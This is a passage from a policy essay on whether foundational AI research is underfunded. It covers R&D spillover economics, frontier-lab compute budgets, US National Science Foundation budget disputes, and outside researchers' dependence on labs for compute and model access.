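It also credits R&D with all growth in income per person, immediately, which is too generous. Jones and Summers try a series of corrections:

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
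| All growth comes from R&D, with no delay | $13.30 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas also need new machines and buildings, on a broad estimate of their cost | $4.00 |

Their conservative estimate is about $5. Counting better health, or product improvements that official statistics miss, could raise it to $10 or $20.

Even $5 would be a remarkable return, but it is an average over all the research and development the country already does. A government deciding whether to spend another billion dollars needs to know the return on that billion, which will be lower if researchers have already taken up the best ideas. Jones and Summers reply that nobody can pick the best ideas in advance, so the next project should be about as good as the average one. This is more convincing for basic research, where prediction is nearly impossible,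 than for development, where companies have some idea of what will sell. The calculation also compares society's benefit with the cost rather than with what companies earn, so it can't show by itself how many worthwhile projects companies turn down.

*Back to Basics* is the only one of these estimates that separates basic from applied research. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde used records of French companies from 2000 to 2006, including how much each spent on basic and applied research. Companies active in more industries put a larger share of their research money into basic work, presumably because they could use more of what they found. From this pattern and from patent citations, they estimated how far the benefits of basic research spread. The companies that paid for basic research did not consider about 68% of its spillovers across industries when making their decisions.

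They found too little basic research and too much applied research. The best policy in their model pays 49% of the cost of companies' basic research and 11% of the cost of applied research. It still works reasonably well if companies mislabel some applied projects to get the higher rate.

The estimates by Bloom and colleagues and by Jones and Summers both imply that R&D as a whole should get more money. In the French model, however, the ideal economy spends only slightly more on research in total but divides the money differently. Without basic research, the model's best policy is even to discourage research. So there is better support for the claim that basic research is underfunded than for the claim that research in general is. It is uncertain how well the claim about basic research applies to AI, because a few AI companies are much larger and quicker to use new findings than most of the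 companies in these data.

### Companies large enough to keep the benefit

Arrow saw that size could help, because a large corporation with many small projects insures itself, with the successes paying for the failures. Nelson argued that a company with many lines of business can probably use a discovery somewhere, whatever it turns out to be. Google, for example, could use the transformer for translation, search and much else. In terms of the inequality, size and breadth turn some of S into P.

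AcaWiki's summary of *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, by the economist Nathan Rosenberg, gives further reasons. A company may have to take part in a research community to keep up with it, and its employees may want to do basic research for their own sake.

The frontier labs have an especially direct reason to look for new methods. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, was lead author on OpenAI's 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each.

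An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Even at a third of their peak speed, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three days, and a dozen such runs in little more than a month. Anthropic can use the rest of the year to serve customers and run experiments, many of them aimed at finding better methods.

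A successful method pays for itself quickly at this scale. One that let Anthropic do the same work with 10% less compute would free the equivalent of 119,000 H100s, which cost more than almost any research team. For methods of this kind, P is therefore likely to exceed C by a wide margin, and labs will fund them without help. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is a reason to doubt that clever outsiders with few chips can do the same work.

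Many new methods are also worth most to those who already have the most compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input, might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but make a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A university might reasonably conclude from its own tests that the method was hardly worth using. The benefit goes to a handful of frontier labs, so whichever of them discovers such a method gets a large share of that benefit even if the others copy it.

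Bloom and colleagues found that small companies' research benefits society less than large companies' research does, because small companies tend to work in technological niches. Large companies may therefore keep more of the benefit of their research than small companies do and still benefit others more.

A company can also have less reason to invent because it already makes a large profit. Arrow compared a monopolist with an inventor who sells to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns $40 million a year and an invention would raise that to $50 million, it gains only $10 million. If the improvement is large, the inventor in the competitive industry could collect royalties worth the full $50 million. Frontier labs compete too closely for this to weaken their search for better versions of what they already sell, but it could make them less interested in ideas that would make their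 existing chips and models worthless.

### Secrets and races

Companies can also capture more of the value of their findings by keeping them secret. According to Arrow, basic research is likely to have commercial value for a company only if the company can stop others from using it.

Frontier labs guard their findings. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Economists call this kind of benefit to other firms a spillover, and Anthropic was trying to prevent it.

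Secrecy makes companies more willing to pay for research, but society can lose by it. Take the $10 million project on broken training runs again, and suppose the lab can keep the answer to itself. It still saves $6 million. It also wins customers from its rival that are worth $5 million in profit, which brings P to 11, and it goes ahead. But the $5 million is the rival's loss, and nobody else saves anything. Society has spent $10 million to save $6 million. In the open, the same project would have brought a net gain of $11 million. (If the customers switched because they got a better or cheaper product, their gain would reduce the loss.)

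Now suppose the rival can do the same project. If both labs do it in secret, neither wins customers, and each spends $10 million to save $6 million, a loss of $4 million. A lab that stays out while the other goes ahead loses $5 million, and a lab that goes ahead alone makes $1 million. Each lab therefore does better by going ahead, whatever it expects the other to do. Together they lose $8 million, and both would have been better off if neither had done the project. A race can lead labs to spend too much on secret research, even if they would spend too little on the same research if the results were published.

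It is hard to say how often this happens in AI. Bloom and colleagues found that learning outweighed lost customers for American companies on average. Frontier labs are unusual because they are close to each other in both technology and products, so both effects should be strong, and the average doesn't show which is larger for them. Duplication can also be useful. Arrow thought it important to try many approaches early on, when nobody has good grounds for choosing between them. Two labs that run the same experiment in secret get much less of this benefit than two labs that run different ones and share their results.

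Secrets also leak because, as Arrow noted, people carry information with them when they change employers, and senior researchers often move between frontier labs. Labs sometimes publish by choice as well. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the history of the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

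### When the spillover is harmful

Pachocki and Kaplan published those figures because they worried about progress going too fast. Pachocki had proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss for this, but he shares the aim and wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight.

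If they are right to worry, some research has a negative S. A company then funds work that society would be better off without when

P > C > P + S.

Suppose a new training method costs $10 million to find and saves the lab $30 million. Suppose it also makes dangerous systems arrive before anyone can control them, raising the chance of a $300 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected harm is $30 million, which cancels the lab's savings and leaves society worse off by the $10 million spent on the research. If the chance rises by only one in a million, the expected harm is $300,000 and the project is well worth doing. Nobody has measured such a probability, and people who disagree about whether capabilities research is overfunded mostly disagree about how large it is.

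The high social returns that Jones and Summers report can't settle whether foundational research is underfunded. Their method counts harm only if it has already affected national income, so it leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet, however likely they are.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider the risk high. They want AI companies to disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor check those disclosures, and move much of the compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, by about a year. On this view, more funding for foundational AI research in general would be a mistake, because a good part of it would speed up the capabilities progress they want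 to slow.

It is hard to say which research that is. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, doubt that anyone can draw the line exactly, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss harmful work. Foundational research is especially hard to sort because it is general. For example, scaling laws help a lab build a stronger model, but they also help it forecast how strong the model will be before training it, which is useful to anyone who wants to prepare for it.

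### Where more money would help

The case for public funding is strongest when a company would gain little from a result, many others would gain a lot, and the result would do little to speed up the development of dangerous systems.

Learning theory mostly fits this description. A company can almost never keep a theorem to itself once others can use it, the benefit may be decades away, and the company can rarely tell in advance which theorem it will need. Theory could still lead to more powerful training methods, but more slowly and less certainly than working on the methods directly.

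Repeating other people's experiments and publishing failures can be counted as foundational research for similar reasons. A lab that knows an approach doesn't work gains if its rivals have to find that out for themselves, although everyone else would save money if the lab published the result. Independent ways of measuring what models can do are another example. They help customers, governments and other researchers, but a company whose model would do badly has a reason not to pay for them.

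The argument is weak for most work on scaling laws, and for new architectures and training methods that save compute on the largest models. The labs gain enough from this research to pay for it themselves, they may already be racing to do it, and any harm from faster progress is a reason not to fund more of it. The argument is stronger for methods that mainly help people with little compute. A frontier lab gets almost nothing from a technique that works only on small models, but thousands of universities and small companies might use it.

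Labs have reason to fund a good deal of interpretability research because they want to know why their models misbehave. They have less reason to develop tools that work on other companies' models, or to train outsiders to check the labs' own models. Even a large private programme of such safety research may therefore leave those parts out.

Radically different approaches to AI are the hardest to judge. Arrow's argument about monopolists suggests that companies with billions of dollars invested in today's chips and models will be slow to fund a replacement, and his argument for variety suggests that society should want several attempts. Most would fail, but that alone is not a reason to reject them. A successful attempt might produce systems that are cheaper and easier to understand than current ones, or systems that are far more capable but no safer, and funders can't tell in advance which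 they would get.

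## Where public and private money for AI research goes

In 2025 OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on computing power for research and development. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research in most fields outside medicine, has a 2026 budget of $8.75 billion, which covers everything from pure mathematics to Antarctic research stations.

One company's research computing therefore costs nearly as much as the whole foundation. But this comparison doesn't show who pays for foundational research. Companies report what they buy, such as chips and staff time, but seldom what they hope to learn. Government agencies mostly divide their budgets by scientific field. No company or agency publishes a total for foundational AI research, so any estimate must rely on figures that measure something else.

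### Investment in AI companies

Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. The estimate combines funding rounds for private companies, purchases of minority stakes, takeovers, and sales of shares to the public.

Takeovers made up $214.4 billion of the total. This money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners and does not necessarily fund new research. One example is OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of IO, a start-up that designs consumer devices.

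Private funding rounds raised $344.7 billion. This money is closer to research spending because it goes to the company itself, but the company may not spend it for years. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public in October. A company may also spend the money on salespeople or electricity rather than scientists.

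The total also includes companies that use AI to make drones, sell advertising or run accounts. The largest category, at $143.2 billion, is "AI infrastructure, models, research and governance". It does not measure research spending, because it combines companies that build data centres with those that build models. Stanford HAI advises against treating it as a precise measure of any one of the areas in its name.

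Corporate investment also swings widely from year to year. It fell by 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, then almost tripled over the next two years. A laboratory with a ten-year research plan would have trouble relying on such unstable funding.

### What the labs spend on research

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI calculates is roughly triple its 2025 budget. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the figure in May 2026 while testifying in the company's court case with Elon Musk. According to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026), he said compute had cost OpenAI about $30 million in 2017 and attributed the increase to more advanced models and more users. The $50 billion therefore pays for answering customers' questions as well as research.

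Plans for later years are larger still. OpenAI gave investors a long-run compute target of $600 billion in February 2026 and raised it to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Stanford HAI, using data from Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, with $8.3 billion going to research and development (R&D) and $8 billion to inference for customers. In 2024 it spent $5.8 billion, with $4 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference. R&D's share of compute spending fell from 69% to 51% in a year, but the amount more than doubled. If the share falls to a third in 2026, R&D compute spending will still double again, to about $17 billion.

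Spending labeled "training" can include experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI notes that press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending listed $3 billion for training compute and only $1 billion for research compute. But it also found that most of the company's $5.8 billion in compute spending that year went to experiments, which means more than $2.9 billion. Even if the whole $1 billion for research went to experiments, at least $1.9 billion of the "training" money must have gone to them too. The final training runs for OpenAI's released models therefore cost much less than $3 billion.

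Epoch AI found that final training runs also accounted for a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. It compared each company's R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models released about three months later.

For those two companies and Anthropic, Epoch AI has also estimated how all spending divides up, including pay:

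| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' own accounts. The Anthropic figures are less certain because Epoch AI worked them out from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. R&D compute was the largest expense at all three companies.

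Compute is only part of what research costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on R&D and almost $6 billion on sales and marketing, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). If $8.3 billion of the R&D money bought compute, about $10.7 billion went to other things, such as researchers' pay.

The two leading American labs now fund their work differently. OpenAI still depends heavily on investors. It was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

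Anthropic depends more on its customers. Tully reports that it took in 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and just over $2 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026 it had an operating profit of $1.62 billion by its own adjusted measure, which excludes employees' pay in shares. In the same six months it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

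Anthropic has also signed compute contracts worth $630 billion, and 70% of that amount is non-cancellable. If it gets fewer customers than it expects, it will have spare chips that its researchers can use at little extra cost, but less money to pay those researchers.

None of these accounts separates foundational research from product development, because experiments for either count as R&D compute. The published split is therefore good evidence that labs spend billions of dollars on research, but it doesn't show how much of that research seeks general understanding.

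### The fight over the National Science Foundation's budget

In the United States, the president proposes a budget each year and Congress decides what to spend. The fiscal year starts on October 1, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. The most alarming figures about NSF come from a proposed budget, not from spending that Congress approved.

In April 2026 President Trump asked Congress to give NSF $4 billion for fiscal 2027, which is 54% less than it received for 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, describes what the foundation would do with the money. Its computing directorate, the division that funds most academic computer science, would lose 63%. Mathematical and physical sciences would lose 67%. Spending on AI, which NSF had named as one of its highest priorities, would fall by 32%. (The cuts to AI and to the directorates use 2025 as their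 starting point, because comparable figures for 2026 weren't ready.)

AI funding would therefore fall, but by a much smaller proportion than funding for the rest of science. If AI spending falls by 32% while the whole budget falls by 54%, AI's share of the budget grows by about half. But the AI label covers only some of the work that AI depends on. A mathematician's proof about high-dimensional statistics may help explain why neural networks work, but if her project isn't labeled AI, her grant would be exposed to the larger cut.

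NSF expected to make 2,100 research grants under this budget, down from 5,800 in 2025. The average grant would be 14% larger, but the total value of new grants would still fall by about 59%. The foundation also proposed to cut its main fellowship programme for graduate students by 43% and to seek companies to share the cost. In return, the students would do research apprenticeships sponsored by those companies. This would shift some of the cost of training scientists to industry and give companies some say in what the students work on.

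Congress has rejected such a cut before. Trump asked for $3.9 billion for 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that the House and Senate committees that write spending bills again disagreed with him, and with each other, about funding for 2027.

| Proposal for fiscal 2027 | NSF budget | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request, April 2026 | $4 billion | 54% cut |
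| House committee | about $7 billion | 20% cut |
| Senate committee, November 2026 | slightly more than $8.75 billion | modest increase |

None of these had become law by the start of December. Congress was keeping the government open with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at their current rate. It was due to expire on December 11.

On December 8 the House committee introduced another stopgap funding bill, which would last until March 19, 2027. *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026) reports that both parties' leaders on the committee wanted to leave the harder disagreements to the new Congress, in which Democrats take over the House. The bill sets full-year budgets only for Congress, military construction and veterans, according to *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (House Appropriations Committee,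 2026). The Senate was preparing a much larger package that combined a stopgap with other major bills, and the two chambers had not yet agreed.

The House's stopgap would let NSF keep spending at roughly its 2026 rate until almost halfway through the fiscal year. It would also continue to block a White House proposal to change how all federal agencies award grants. Critics say the proposal would let political appointees overrule merit-based decisions. If they are right, public money could become less independent even if the amount stayed the same.

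### Moving money inside the foundation

Money for basic research fell in 2026, even though Congress rejected the president's cuts, because NSF decides how to divide much of what it receives. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares 2024 with 2026. Congress gave NSF's main research account $7,176.5 million in both years, so any directorate's gain must have come from another part of that account.

NSF set up its directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in 2022 to help turn research into products. By law, 41% of the directorate's 2025 budget went to small businesses, whereas NSF as a whole gives about 80% of its research and education money to colleges and universities. Between 2024 and 2026, the directorate's budget rose 46%, from $618 million to $901 million.

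Over the same two years, the six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16%. Funding fell by 40% for social sciences, 27% for biology, 22% for geosciences and 17% for engineering. The other two directorates cover computing, and mathematical and physical sciences.

Widder's figures set limits on how much computing lost. Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further than that, so computing must have lost more than 5%. Four of the six lost more than the 16% average, so the other two, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, must together have lost less than 16%. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the real losses were larger.

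The figures only partly support Widder's view that the technology directorate gained at the expense of basic science. Its gain of $283 million is about a third of what the older directorates lost. Most of the rest went to polar programmes, running the foundation, and Integrative Activities, a budget for programmes that cut across fields. Some of that money may still support basic research.

His choice of starting year also makes the technology directorate's growth look faster than it has been. The directorate's funding was about $880 million in 2023, fell by more than a quarter in 2024, and by 2026 was only slightly above its 2023 level. His case is stronger over a longer period. Funding for the directorate's programmes has grown by 144% since 2021, and their share of the research account has risen from under 6% to nearly 13%. Funding for the six older directorates has fallen by 17% over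 the same period, with almost all of the decline coming after 2024.

The foundation is also changing how it pays for research. In June 2026 the magazine Science reported that NSF was cutting hundreds of core programmes by 20% to 30% or more, months after Congress had set the budget. NSF hasn't explained the cuts, but some of the magazine's sources inside the agency suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative of NSF's technology directorate that does not appear in the 2026 spending law.

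X-Labs will pay each team $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts with milestones. That is far more than a typical university group receives, and it could let some teams attempt AI research that needs a lot of compute. But milestones suit projects whose results researchers can describe in advance, such as a working prototype of a new kind of chip in two years. They suit theoretical work less well, because nobody can sensibly promise to prove a theorem.

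This happened partly because Congress never paid for its plan to expand NSF. The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act authorised $81 billion for NSF over five years, with $20 billion for the technology directorate and $61 billion for everything else. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress has to provide the money separately. For 2026 the ceiling was $17.8 billion, about twice what NSF received. The new directorate was supposed to add applied work on top of a growing budget for basic science, but the budget did not grow.

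### Europe and China

Private investment in AI goes overwhelmingly to the United States. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion there in 2025, compared with $20.9 billion in Europe (including $5.9 billion in the United Kingdom) and $12.4 billion in China. Investment grew by 160% in a year in the United States, compared with 32% in China and 7% in Europe.

This gap is a poor guide to differences in research funding, especially for China. The Chinese government puts much of its money into companies through guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds that aim to make a profit and serve national priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion in private AI investment it counts in China from 2013 to 2025. In March 2025, China also announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other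 advanced technologies.

China's guidance funds invest in companies and expect a return, so they resemble American venture capital more than NSF grants. They may help a Chinese AI lab much more than a Chinese mathematician.

Public research budgets matter more in Europe because private investment is low, leaving universities with fewer rich local companies to replace a grant that a government cuts. The private investment figures exclude public funding such as the European Union's Horizon research programme and grants from the British research councils. They show that Europe has less money for building AI companies, but not that it spends less than the United States on learning theory or other work that companies tend to neglect.

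### Long-term research inside companies

Falling public budgets would be less of a concern if companies were taking over the same kind of work. They have taken over some of it. The transformer and scaling laws came out of company research, and frontier labs still have strong commercial reasons to look for better general methods.

Investors have also put large sums into new companies whose research may take years to pay off. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months. It planned to release nothing until it had built a safe system far more capable than people. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left to found AMI Labs because he doubts that larger language models will be enough. AMI Labs is trying to build models that learn how the physical world behaves.

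Stanford HAI also lists Thinking Machines, a lab founded by former OpenAI researchers, which raised $2 billion in a 2025 seed round (normally a start-up's first and smallest), and Physical Intelligence, which raised $600 million to develop general-purpose models for controlling robots. In 2025, 28 private AI funding rounds exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, although many of the companies that raised them sell products or build data centres.

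Such companies weaken one argument for public funding, that radically different approaches would probably go unfunded without it. Arrow's reasoning about monopolists doesn't apply to a start-up, which has no existing models to protect. Investors can back several rival approaches and accept that most will fail, because one success could pay for the rest. Radically different approaches may therefore be among the easier kinds of long-term AI research to fund privately, at least while investors are enthusiastic.

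But investors fund long-term research only if they expect to own the results. Safe Superintelligence can go without revenue for years because its backers hope to share in something enormously valuable. Investors have no such incentive to fund replications of other people's experiments or proofs of theorems that anyone can use for free. A start-up that did discover something fundamental would also have good reason to keep it secret.

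Private investors can also lose patience. If investment fell as it did between 2021 and 2023, companies without revenue would be among the first to suffer. Staff can leave even while a company still has money, as happened at Thinking Machines. Universities lose people as well, but a tenured professor can usually stay through a downturn in technology shares.

### Less research, a smaller share or a different payer

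American public funding for basic computer science has fallen. NSF's computing directorate received at least 5% less in 2026 than in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, and it may receive far less in 2027 if Congress moves towards the president's request. Other agencies, including the departments of defence and energy, also pay for AI research, so NSF's figures don't show how federal funding as a whole has changed.

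The public share of AI research spending has almost certainly fallen as well, even if only a modest part of the companies' spending counts as research. OpenAI's R&D compute spending doubled in one year, while NSF's main research account, which covers every science it supports, had the same amount in 2026 as in 2024.

There is no good evidence that foundational AI research has declined in total. OpenAI doesn't publish how much of its $19 billion R&D spending in 2025 went to foundational work, but a hypothetical 5% would be $950 million, more than NSF's six older directorates lost combined across all of science. Foundational work at Google, Anthropic and Meta would add to that. Since even a small share of such large budgets would outweigh the public cuts, the total has more likely risen than fallen.

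Foundational research could have grown while becoming a smaller part of all AI research. Estimates for OpenAI show a similar pattern, with R&D compute doubling even as its share of the company's compute budget shrank. Companies have strong reasons to spend heavily on improving and testing products that millions of people already pay for. Foundational research plausibly grew more slowly than this product work, which would have reduced its share, but nobody has measured this.

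The shift from public to company funding also changes which research gets done. A frontier lab is more likely than an NSF-funded university group to spend money on experiments with large models, which a university could not afford, and less likely to publish the results. Learning theory, replication and independent measurement depend more on public money, so all three could decline even as company research grows rapidly. Low or falling spending on them would still not prove that they are underfunded, since that depends on what more money would achieve.

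Better statistics could settle part of the question. Economists used French companies' records of basic and applied research to estimate how much basic research was missing. In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, part of NSF, collects similar figures by asking companies to divide their R&D into basic research, applied research and development. Publishing those figures for the main AI companies, even as a combined total to protect each company's secrets, would show whether their foundational research is growing as fast as the rest of their spending. The president's 2027 request would cut the center's budget by 41%.

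## How outside researchers depend on frontier labs

The third premise is that outside researchers depend on the companies. A researcher is dependent if her work needs something that a company can withhold, change or price. In AI, that can be compute, access to models, information about how a company made a model, or data about how people use it. More funding would solve only part of this problem. Even a well-funded university can't buy a copy of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, or find out exactly what data Anthropic trained it on.

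### Compute

Researchers without much compute can't train large models, so they can't run controlled experiments on how to train them. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) gives an example of how this slows the field. When CLIP, a model that links images with text, did very well in 2021, researchers attributed much of its success to its contrastive loss, the formula that its training minimised. Controlled experiments showing that the loss mattered less than researchers had thought took three years to appear.

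*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and identified the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic labs built around 65% of these compute-intensive models in the early 2010s, but about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers were building 81% of them. The study didn't count a model as notable merely because many people used it, since that would have favoured companies.

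Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware that researchers reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Teams with an industry author had hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30% of the industry teams had more powerful hardware than any academic team.

Their evidence that compute pushed academics out of certain topics is weaker. They searched about 1.2 million publications in 25 branches of machine learning for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in the use of such words within a branch was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the share of papers by purely academic teams. But a topic that becomes profitable will attract both companies and compute, so the same pattern could appear even if academics had all the compute they wanted.

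None of these figures goes beyond 2022. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 41% worked at institutions whose clusters couldn't link several machines for one job. The sample was small and limited to people who chose to answer a survey about computing budgets.

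*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It covered eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and included a survey of 229 lead authors. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The true figure may be higher, because only about one paper in six gave a number, and almost half of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more than they reported.

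Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of GPUs used for academic and industry papers. This is weak evidence against a compute divide, because only 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of making a model, and those papers involved significantly more GPUs than the rest. Most of the frontier labs' largest training runs also don't appear in conference papers.

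Nobody seems to have good figures for 2026. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the 2024 survey to describe academic computing in November. It also shows that an average can hide a growing gap between universities. In the latest year of data, research spending at the American computing department at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending near the bottom hardly changed.

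Four GPUs are enough to train some language models. Training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, originally took three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from test runs that, with better software, an academic could repeat this in 18 days on four GPUs of the same kind. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days, which is too long for most doctoral students to wait for one experiment.

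Some researchers don't feel the shortage of compute much. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, reports on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers in the United States. According to Georgetown University's CSET, which ran the survey, more of them named talent than compute as the main limit on their choice of projects. Academics were about as concerned about compute as people in industry. The survey's authors told AIhub that academics with little compute had probably already moved to topics that need little. If so, the survey shows that researchers can adapt, but it can't show what they would have studied with more compute.

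Researchers can also apply for time on shared public machines. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that provides compute and other tools, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer report that the country's most research-intensive universities accounted for about three-quarters of computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. Other researchers use clusters at Google, Meta or Nvidia through joint projects and student internships, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). This access eases their shortage of chips but makes them more dependent on the companies.

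Compute is the only kind of dependence that money could largely remove, because a university that owns its chips can use them without a lab's permission.

### Access to models

Companies offer many models through a paid interface, usually called an API. The researcher's program sends text to the company's computers and receives the model's answer. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released this way. An API is enough for much research, such as measuring how often a model gives wrong medical advice or how easily a user can trick it into breaking its rules.

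To study how a model produces an answer, researchers need its weights (its trained parameters). Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents which country a question is about. She runs it on "The capital of France is" and records the numbers each layer computes. She does the same for Italy, then copies the numbers from one layer of the Italian run into the French run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that layer was probably carrying the information. Commercial interfaces generally don't let her see or change these numbers.

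Other kinds of research need the training data and code as well:

| Task | Paid interface | Weights | Weights, data and training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure how often the model is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test years later on the same model | Only if the company still offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Train the model further on new examples | Only in ways the company allows | Yes | Yes |
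| Read and alter internal computations | Generally not | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether the training data included the test questions | Only by indirect signs | Only by indirect signs | Yes |
| Retrain the model with one thing changed | No | No | Yes, with enough compute |

A company can also change what a paying user gets. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 passes some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. There are good safety reasons for this, but a biologist testing Fable 5 on such questions would partly be testing Opus 4.8. Only approved partners in cyberdefence and research can use Claude Mythos 5, which is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5.

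Outsiders also often get access late. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that for just under three months, until Anthropic released a public version, only a handful of organisations could use a Mythos-level model.

The labs run programmes that give academics free or cheap access to their models, and these are the main alternative to paying full price. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten such programmes, six of them run by frontier labs. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. Researchers can hardly plan a three-year study around a model if their access might end after six months.

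Lavinda also recorded her own attempt to use one of these awards, a 25-seat workspace for a research team. Her university required a review of AI tools, even free ones. Eighteen days after requesting the review, she had received only an automatic ticket. In this case the lab had granted access and the university was delaying it, though a single case can't show how common such delays are.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

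A government can also end access that both the researcher and the lab want to continue. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable and Mythos models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

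Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. American researchers therefore lost access under an order aimed at foreigners. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

A 19-day gap could ruin a study of how a new model behaves in its first month, though it would only inconvenience a project that lasts for years. In June, nobody using the models knew how short the gap would be. The government had not made the order public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so researchers couldn't read its terms or judge which models might be next. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

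A contract with the lab would not have protected a researcher from this loss of access. A legal right to use the lab's models would have protected her only if it also bound the government, but a copy of the weights on her own computer would have kept working.

### How companies made the models

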